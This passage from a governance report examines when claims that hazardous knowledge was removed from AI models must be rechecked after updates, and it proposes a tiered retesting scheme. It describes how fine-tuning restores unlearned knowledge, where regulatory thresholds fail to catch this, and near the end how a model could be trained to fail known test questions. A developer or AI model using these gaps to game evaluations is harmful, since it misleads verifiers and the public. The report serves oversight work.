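Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the justification relies on unlearning, the list should include further fine-tuning and 4-bit storage, since published experiments have shown that each can bring knowledge back. Under Measure 7.3, the developer also outlines how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including which other AI models it will use. Any plan to train on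 text from an older, unfiltered model should therefore appear in that outline before the training happens.

### When the report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, developers must update the report once they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the safety justification. Samwald and colleagues give several examples. One of the foreseen conditions may have come true. The model's capabilities may have changed through further post-training (any training after the main run), new tools or more inference compute. People may be using the model differently, or a serious incident may have occurred. There may also be evidence that the original tests were misleading, or better ways to test.

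If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If the update is required on other grounds, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The table applies these rules to a model whose developer has used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge.

| Change | Among the code's examples? | When the update is due |
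|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model again | Yes, if capabilities change materially | Before release |
| The developer connects a search engine | Yes, on the same condition | Before release |
| The developer allows more computation per answer | Yes, on the same condition | Before release |
| The developer releases a 4-bit version | No, but the list is open-ended | Before release, if the change is material |
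| Researchers publish a better relearning attack | Yes, as an advance in testing methods | Within a reasonable time |
| A customer's fine-tune restores the knowledge | Yes, if the developer had listed this as a foreseeable condition | Within a reasonable time |

A developer must also send an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has prompted one. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under a rule described below.

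Each updated report must include a changelog with a version number and date. The changelog would help a verifier find out when a model changed, but only if the developer or the AI Office shares it. The code requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Who decides whether a change is material?

The developer makes the first judgement, and it can't know whether an update has restored removed knowledge without testing for it. The code partly deals with this by requiring lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and justify them in a standing document called a Framework. They may base the points on elapsed time, training compute, new tools or several other measures.

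How much a model must change before it is retested can determine whether a developer notices that a removed capability has returned. In the REX study, an update of 250 million tokens undid most of the removal in the RMU models. A developer that tested after every fine-tune would catch this, but one that tested only after adding 1% to the original training compute would miss it. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, that 1% is 100 billion tokens.

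The lighter tests also don't have to meet the code's standards for elicitation, so a raw score would be enough. Only the full assessment has to use strong elicitation (the code suggests fine-tuning, among other methods) and match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. A developer could therefore follow the code, see a low raw score after an update, and conclude that it didn't need to measure the elicited score again.

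Outside evaluators provide some check on these judgements. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures. For a model made with REX, the second version might be the one that still has its hazardous experts, and an evaluator could use it to measure how much the developer had removed. This reading is uncertain, because Samwald and colleagues' example is a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse requests.

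The AI Office can also formally request information from developers. It sent its first requests in late August 2026, some of them about safety, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

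### Can a sibling inherit a verdict?

Developers often release several models that differ only slightly, and the code spares them some repeated work. Under Appendix 2, a developer first picks a safe reference model, usually one that has completed the full assessment with acceptable results. A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the second model could cause harm.
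2. On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the second model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin.
3. The developer knows of no difference between them, including in their safety measures, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-month cycle. A sibling model can therefore go without outside testing, even though the outside evaluator's finding is the one that matters for a removal claim. Strictly speaking, the sibling doesn't inherit a verdict.

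The Gemma 4 models in the REX study show how the conditions could work. Suppose a verifier has passed the REX model, and the developer wants to treat the version unlearned by gradient difference as a similarly safe sibling. The sibling easily meets the second condition because it had the lower biology score before the update, even though it regained far more of the knowledge afterwards. Only the third condition could stop the developer, because the two models use different removal methods and published experiments give good reason to expect the sibling's method to fail sooner. But a developer who hadn't looked into this might honestly report no known difference.

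The rule works better for a 4-bit copy of a filtered model. The copy has the same training history as the reference model, and a benchmark run would probably detect any unexpected change. A medical fine-tune of the same model is a harder case, because its new training data is a known difference from the reference. The developer would need to show that it had filtered that data.

Another weakness is that a model released before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Appendix 2 also doesn't require every comparison to use the same reference. If a developer treated an increase of one percentage point as negligible and compared each release with the one before, then ten releases later a model could score ten points higher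 than the one the verifier tested. Developers are supposed to leave a safety margin for measurement error, which should slow this drift but may not prevent it.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance after someone finds a new way to draw out its knowledge. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the sibling or complete the work it skipped.

### Where removal claims fit

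Samwald and colleagues list filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, although they mean data that teaches bad tendencies rather than hazardous facts. Developers can also use methods that aren't listed, such as unlearning and excision. Any method must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The full assessment must also consider how likely the method is to become less effective. A verifier could cite these two requirements when asking for elicited scores and for tests after a typical update.

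The European Commission says that developers of models released before August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn material to comply with the AI Act if doing so isn't possible or would be a disproportionate burden.

A developer also can't use a removal claim to get out of the systemic-risk class. It may argue that its model is less capable overall than the most advanced models, but the Commission won't accept that existing or planned safety measures have dealt with the risk. If the Commission agrees that a model falls outside the class, the developer must notify it again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. This is the closest thing in the EU rules to a verdict that lapses when the model changes. But the decision concerns the model's overall risk, so a developer couldn't use it to certify that one kind of knowledge was missing.

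### When is an updated model a new model?

The code requires a full assessment before a developer first puts a model on the market, so it matters whether an updated model counts as a new one. The Commission's guidelines treat it as the same model, because a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and covers everything the developer then does with the resulting model, including fine-tuning after release. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, notes that an earlier version would have allowed a developer's own modifications to create a new model.

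This prevents a developer from avoiding its duties by renaming an update. But it also means the first-release assessment happens only once, and after that only Measure 7.6 can require another. The law might treat the March and June weights in the opening example as the same model, even though a verifier would treat them as separate artifacts.

Distillation is hard to classify under this scheme. The Commission lists it, along with quantization and weight merging, among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. If a developer distils a student from its own older model, the student could arguably be part of the older model's lifecycle, even if it started from random weights and behaves quite differently. A successor with a large pretraining run of its own would be a new model and would need a full assessment before release.

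If a different company distils the model, its estimate of the student's training compute must include the compute it used to generate private training text but can leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The student may therefore fall below 10²⁵ FLOP even if the teacher was far above it, and the presumption of systemic risk then doesn't apply to the student. The Commission can still designate such a model individually.

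### Variants made by other companies

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission and take on the duties that come with systemic risk.

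The experiments on relearning suggest that this line is far too high to catch restored knowledge. The Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for the compute used to train a large language model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves P the same, so the share of the original compute depends only on the tokens. The update in the REX study used 250 million. If the original training run used ten trillion, which is an assumption, the share is

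250 million / 10 trillion = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

A third of the original run would be about 3.3 trillion tokens, more than 13,000 times as many as the update used. Even if the original run had used only one trillion tokens, the update would be 0.025% of it, still far below a third.

Even the sturdier removal methods have not been tested against fine-tuning near the threshold of a third of the original training compute. *Deep Ignorance* attacked its filtered models with up to 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training. A third would be more than 180 billion. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that lawyers have seen institutions materially affect open-weight models quickly by fine-tuning them, with fairly little data and far less than a third of the compute.

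The European Commission chose a compute threshold because companies can estimate compute easily, and it acknowledges that few current modifications would reach the threshold. Its FAQ presents this as an advantage, since most companies can build on existing models without taking on a developer's paperwork. That is a reasonable aim when thousands of companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, but knowing whether a variant crosses the threshold helps very little in judging whether it still lacks a dangerous capability.

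The guidelines leave some room for a stricter reading, because they aren't binding and the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change, not the definition. The Commission could argue that restoring weapons knowledge is a significant change regardless of how much compute it takes. But according to the FAQ, companies become providers specifically when they pass one third, so a company below that line would have a good counterargument.

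Responsibility for smaller modifications therefore stays mostly with the original developer. The Commission shifts it above one third because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes would affect the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that publishes its weights has to expect people to fine-tune them. It can choose a removal method that survives fine-tuning, and Orrick suggests that developers may also want licence terms requiring modifiers to report how their versions perform.

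The answer may differ if the customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's API. The Commission notes that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If a hospital uploads medical papers and the training runs on the developer's servers, the developer still holds the weights. The new version might then count as the developer's own, and Measure 7.6 would apply to it.

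### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

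The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could use compute, test scores or some other standard. It must then comply with its published framework, so the more precise the standard is, the more a verifier could hold the developer to.

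SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This is probably the provision most relevant to removal claims. A developer could be in breach if it kept citing its March verdict after its own tests showed that the June weights had regained the knowledge. It would have a better defence if it hadn't tested the June weights, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to test updated models.

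California's law does not cover most companies that make small changes to another developer's model, because it applies to those that themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers reworked along similar lines, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What companies' own frameworks require

In practice, a lot depends on the companies' own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covered each new frontier model. It also covered changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably applied. Updates and distilled models were covered if they proved unexpectedly more capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, called for an assessment when the company first deployed a new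 frontier model, and for another if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which has since been replaced, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods. The update in the REX study would have fallen far short of the fourfold compute threshold.

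These rules all apply when a model has become more capable than its predecessor, and a model that relearns a removed capability may not meet that condition. After the update, the RMU version of Qwen3.5 scored 78.3% on biology, below the 83.2% it scored before the removal. A company comparing it with the original model would see no increase. The company would have to compare the new score with the 44.1% on which the removal claim relied to notice that the claim had failed.

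Developers sometimes test more than their frameworks require. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it concluded that the update met neither of the two conditions in its framework, but it ran safety evaluations anyway and published the results as an addendum to the earlier system card. OpenAI also used an addendum for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming. Addenda are sensible for minor releases and specialized versions, but readers have to check which results are new and which come from the parent model. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together, which is easier to justify because they have the same weights.

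### Do frequent reports take time away from safety work?

Developers object that constant reassessment takes time from people who would otherwise be improving the tests. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 when it lengthened its interval between assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. The code's figures partly support this objection. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that released a material change every month would be testing almost constantly.

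The code already accommodates this objection in several ways. Developers can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and can cover several models in one report when their assessments depend on each other. The duties also apply to few companies. The chapter's chairs assumed about 5 to 15, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

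The objection is weaker for removal claims than for risk assessments in general. Rechecking a removal claim takes one hazard test, run with and without a fixed amount of fine-tuning, and the developer already has the questions and the procedure. Doshi and Cooper Stickland needed about 20 minutes on one chip to fine-tune each of their small models. Fine-tuning a frontier model would take far more compute, but still very little compared with the update itself if the fine-tuning is short. Developing a new elicitation method or running a study with human participants takes much longer, so a six-month interval is easier to defend for assessments that require either.

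## Which changes should trigger a new check, and how thorough must it be?

A verifier needs to recheck a removal claim whenever a change affects evidence behind the verdict. An identical copy of the tested model needs only an identity check. If the developer changes the settings, the verifier should rerun the hazard test. After any change to the weights, the verifier should also measure how easily the knowledge comes back. A model with new pretraining or new teachers needs a full verification. This four-step scheme is based on the evidence but is not an existing standard. It borrows from safety engineering and from two systems that regulators already use, one for medical devices and one for security products.

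### Linking each claim to its evidence

Engineers have traditionally updated safety cases by hand. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect" that makes this difficult. The parts of a safety case depend on each other, so one change can require many others, and badly structured documents make it hard to tell which ones. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life.

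In a dynamic safety case, engineers link each claim to its evidence and to an indicator, a measurement that would show the claim no longer holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). When something changes, software can follow the links and mark the affected claims. The tool in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) distinguishes directly affected claims from indirectly affected ones, always re-establishes the directly affected claims, and keeps the total work to a minimum. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests automating the work for low-impact claims and having people review the high-stakes ones.

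Suppose a developer says that its filtered model lacks a certain area of hazardous biology. The claim might rest on five others, with invented thresholds:

| Supporting claim | Indicator | What marks it for review |
|---|---|---|
| The service runs the tested weights in the tested configuration | Hash and attestation report | Any change to the weights or settings |
| The model scores at most 30% on the hazard test | Raw score | New weights, precision, tools or prompts |
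| It scores at most 40% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fixed text | Elicited score | New weights |
| No unfiltered biology went into its training | Lineage record | New data, a new filter or a new teacher |
| The tests reflect what attackers can do | Published research and incident reports | A better attack or a leaked test |

Connecting a search engine to the model triggers a new check of the claims about the configuration and the raw score. The elicited score and the lineage record remain valid because the weights are the same. Fine-tuning the model on customer-service chats triggers a new check of the first four claims, although for the lineage claim the verifier only has to inspect the chats. A better relearning attack triggers a new check of the last claim and the elicited score, even though the model hasn't changed.

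This method depends on the right links. A developer that had linked the raw score to the weights but not to their precision would get no warning when it released a 4-bit version. A lack of incidents also doesn't show that the claims still hold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) points out that a system's performance can improve, with no visible harm, after parts of its safety argument have become invalid.

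### Models that learn while in service

The discussion so far assumes that the weights stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. Its example is a coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The assistant passes a test of whether it can help exploit software flaws, then works with security researchers for months and learns more about exploiting them than the test had found. Customers are then using a succession of changed versions of the model the institute tested.

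Testing more often creates another problem, because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the test. A verifier could avoid this by copying the weights at a set time and testing the copy with learning switched off. But the result could quickly go out of date, since a little ordinary training can undo unlearning. Data filtering would be at risk too, because the model would keep training on unfiltered conversations, including those with biologists.

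An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before someone has to evaluate it again. It also proposes logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts that must stay stable, but it concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed. In January 2026, its author thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. For an unlearned model, the score on a hazard test would be a better measure of drift than the distance between the old and new weights. Unlearning changes the weights so little that a limit loose enough for useful learning would probably also let the removed knowledge return.

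### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices whose manufacturers keep retraining the AI inside them. Normally a manufacturer must make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this for planned changes with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

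The plan should cover only a few specific changes and set the pass marks beforehand. FDA also wants manufacturers to keep test data separate from retraining data. In one of FDA's examples, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and the plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but a version for use with a different drug dose needs one because the plan didn't mention that change. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the exemption holds only if the manufacturer implements the change exactly as the plan prescribes.

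*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan in practice. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans, and its second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The share of cases detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of patients correctly cleared rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The new version was well within the plan's 10-point margin for any loss.

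A developer and a verifier could make a similar agreement about monthly instruction training. It might require filtered data, rule out new teacher models, cap the number of tokens, and specify the tests and pass marks. The developer could then release any update that met the terms without negotiating again.

Two differences limit the comparison. First, device manufacturers can often say what a change is for and which measurements it should affect, whereas an update to a language model can affect almost anything the model does. Even for devices, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that these plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that changes to innovative products often can't be foreseen. Second, the FDA tests whether a device still does its job, while a removal test checks for an ability that should be missing and that an attacker may be trying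 to restore.

### Minor and major changes

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A certificate covers one version of a product, and *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the standard's development board (CCDB), sets out what happens when the product changes. Sweden's scheme now follows the February 2024 edition, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

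Under the 2021 rules, the developer writes an impact analysis report that lists its changes and the evidence each one affects. The certification authority then decides whether the changes are minor or major. For minor changes, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate, usually relying on the developer's own tests. It can generally keep adding versions this way for two years. For major changes, an independent evaluator tests the product again, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

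The rules also let an evaluator reassess an unchanged product when attacks have improved. In Japan, a positive result renews the certificate for five years by default if the developer agrees to publish the report, according to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*.

Two features of this system would be useful for removal claims. The authority makes the decision, not the developer, as under the EU code. The decision also depends on how the change affects the evidence, not on how large the change is. CCDB warns that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a widespread change may have none. Similarly, in the REX study, a very small update undid most of the removal that RMU had achieved.

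The category of minor changes is harder to apply to AI models. A firewall developer can trace a change through the code and show that a new menu doesn't affect the encryption. Nobody can yet trace the effects of an update to billions of weights like this. Without testing the model, a developer can't show that the update is minor, and the impact analysis report would be mostly guesswork.

### The four-step scheme

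The scheme therefore sorts changes by what the developer altered, which is usually easy to establish, rather than by how much the developer expects the change to matter. A change that fits two rows gets the more thorough of the two checks.

| What changed | Check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: identical artifact | Identity check only | Another company hosts the same file with the same settings |
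| The configuration | Raw hazard tests in the new configuration | A 4-bit version; a search engine; longer answers |
| Any of the weights | Raw tests and a relearning test of fixed size | Instruction training; a customer's fine-tune; a merged adapter |
| The pretraining or the teachers | Full verification, including lineage | A successor; a distilled student; an update on text from an older model |

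**Identical artifact.** A matching hash and an attestation report can show that a service runs the tested file with the tested settings, in which case another hazard test would only measure the same model again.

**Changed configuration.** New settings can change the model's answers, but the model hasn't been trained further, so the earlier relearning result and lineage record still apply. The raw tests are necessary because the effect is hard to predict, as the uneven results for 4-bit storage showed. A search engine would probably raise any model's score, so a verifier should give the same tool to a comparison model and set the threshold accordingly.

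After **any change of weights**, the verifier runs the raw tests, which show only whether the update has already brought the knowledge back. To measure how close the knowledge is to coming back, the verifier also fine-tunes the new version on a fixed hazardous text and compares its scores, step by step, with those of the originally tested version after the same training.

No study has established how long this training should be. About 1,000 steps would be a reasonable start. In *Deep Ignorance*, that was typically enough to break safeguards added after training but far too little to undo filtering. A test of that length should expose most suppressed knowledge without teaching much to a model that lacks it, though verifiers would have to recalibrate it for larger models. They should also repeat the test with several learning rates and random seeds, since a single run could be misleading.

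**New pretraining or new teachers.** The old scores describe a different model, and the old lineage record omits some of the new model's training sources. Even a small update belongs in this category if it uses a new teacher, because a teacher's probabilities can reveal facts that are missing from the training text. The verifier should inspect samples of the data, check what each teacher supplied, use the strongest elicitation it can, and compare the model with a copy saved before the teacher's data was added.

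A better attack or a leaked test should also prompt a new check, even if the artifact has not changed. The verifier then repeats only the tests that the discovery affects, as in a Common Criteria reassessment.

### How small a rise can a test detect?

Even a perfectly run test can miss a small rise. For two independent runs with n questions each and a score near p, the standard error of the difference is

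√2 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

On WMDP's 1,520 biology questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 250 fewer questions, the standard error of each score would be 1.2 points. A verifier who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm will detect a true rise of 4 points about 80% of the time, but a rise of 2 points only about 36% of the time.

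The verifier can detect smaller changes by giving both versions the same questions and counting those that only one version gets right. If that happens on 152 of the 1,520 questions (10%), the standard error of the difference falls to about √152 / 1,520, or 0.8 points, and the test can reliably detect a rise of 2 points. The Fibresolve study gained precision in the same way. Its uncertainty range was about 21 points wide for each version's detection rate but only about 10 for the difference between them. Pairing helps less when an update has changed many answers.

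A verifier also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If an update passes whenever the test finds no significant rise, almost any update will pass a small, imprecise test. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues instead had to show that any loss of accuracy was smaller than the agreed margin. A removal test could similarly require the upper end of the uncertainty range for the rise in score to stay below a limit. Suppose the score has risen by 1.5 points and the limit is 3. With independent runs, the upper end (at 95% confidence, one-sided) is about 4.1 points, so the update fails. With paired questions, it is about 2.8 points, so the update passes.

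### Small rises that add up

Comparing each version with the one before can miss a large change even if every measurement is exact. Suppose the tested model scores 26%, the limit is a 3-point rise between compared versions, and each of six updates adds 2 points. Every update passes, yet the model ends up at 38%. Had the verifier compared each version with the original, the second update would have failed with a rise of 4 points. Comparing with the original also makes the change easier to detect, because a total rise of 12 points is obvious while a single rise of 2 is hard to distinguish from chance.

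Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which it occurred regularly under approval policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. Policies that controlled the error rate limited the decline while still approving most useful changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that some of these policies work only if the data distribution stays the same, which is a poor assumption when attackers change their methods.

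Both regulatory systems compare new versions with a fixed one. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each planned change with the unmodified device and to assess all the changes together. Japan's IPA tells developers to check the total change since the first certified version, as well as the latest change. However, a full re-evaluation under the Common Criteria sets a new baseline. A removal claim should keep its original threshold even after a full verification, or drift could continue from one verification to the next.

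### Cost, speed and leaked questions

The developer's own releases would probably need few checks, because the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored seemed to change rarely. Checking customers' fine-tunes could take much more computing time. If a service hosts 10,000 of them and each relearning test takes 20 minutes on one chip, as with Doshi and Cooper Stickland's small models, one round takes about 3,300 chip-hours. Larger models would need far more. A developer could run the raw tests on every variant and the relearning test on a random sample, but would miss some failures.

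Heavy checks can also discourage updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose AI never changes. An AI developer could also avoid the checks by no longer making removal claims. This is a good reason to keep checks for routine changes light, even if they catch slightly less.

Developers sometimes need to release a fix within hours. If they can return to a snapshot that the verifier has already passed, an identity check is enough. For new weights on the developer's own servers, the agreement could allow release after the raw tests and require the relearning test a few days later, because the developer can still withdraw the model. A downloadable model should pass both kinds of test before release.

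Repeated testing also gives developers more chances to learn the questions, and a developer could train a model to get those particular questions wrong. WMDP's questions are already public. Secret questions help, but small sets give imprecise results. With only the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld, comparing two independent runs would reliably detect a difference of about 14 points, but not one much smaller. The questions also stop being secret if the verifier sends them through an API that the developer can log.

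A verifier could use the public questions to compare the model precisely with the original. It could also run a larger private set of questions, on a machine the developer can't monitor, to check whether the low public score is genuine. The relearning text should be private too, because a developer could otherwise train the model to resist that text while leaving it easy to retrain on any other text.
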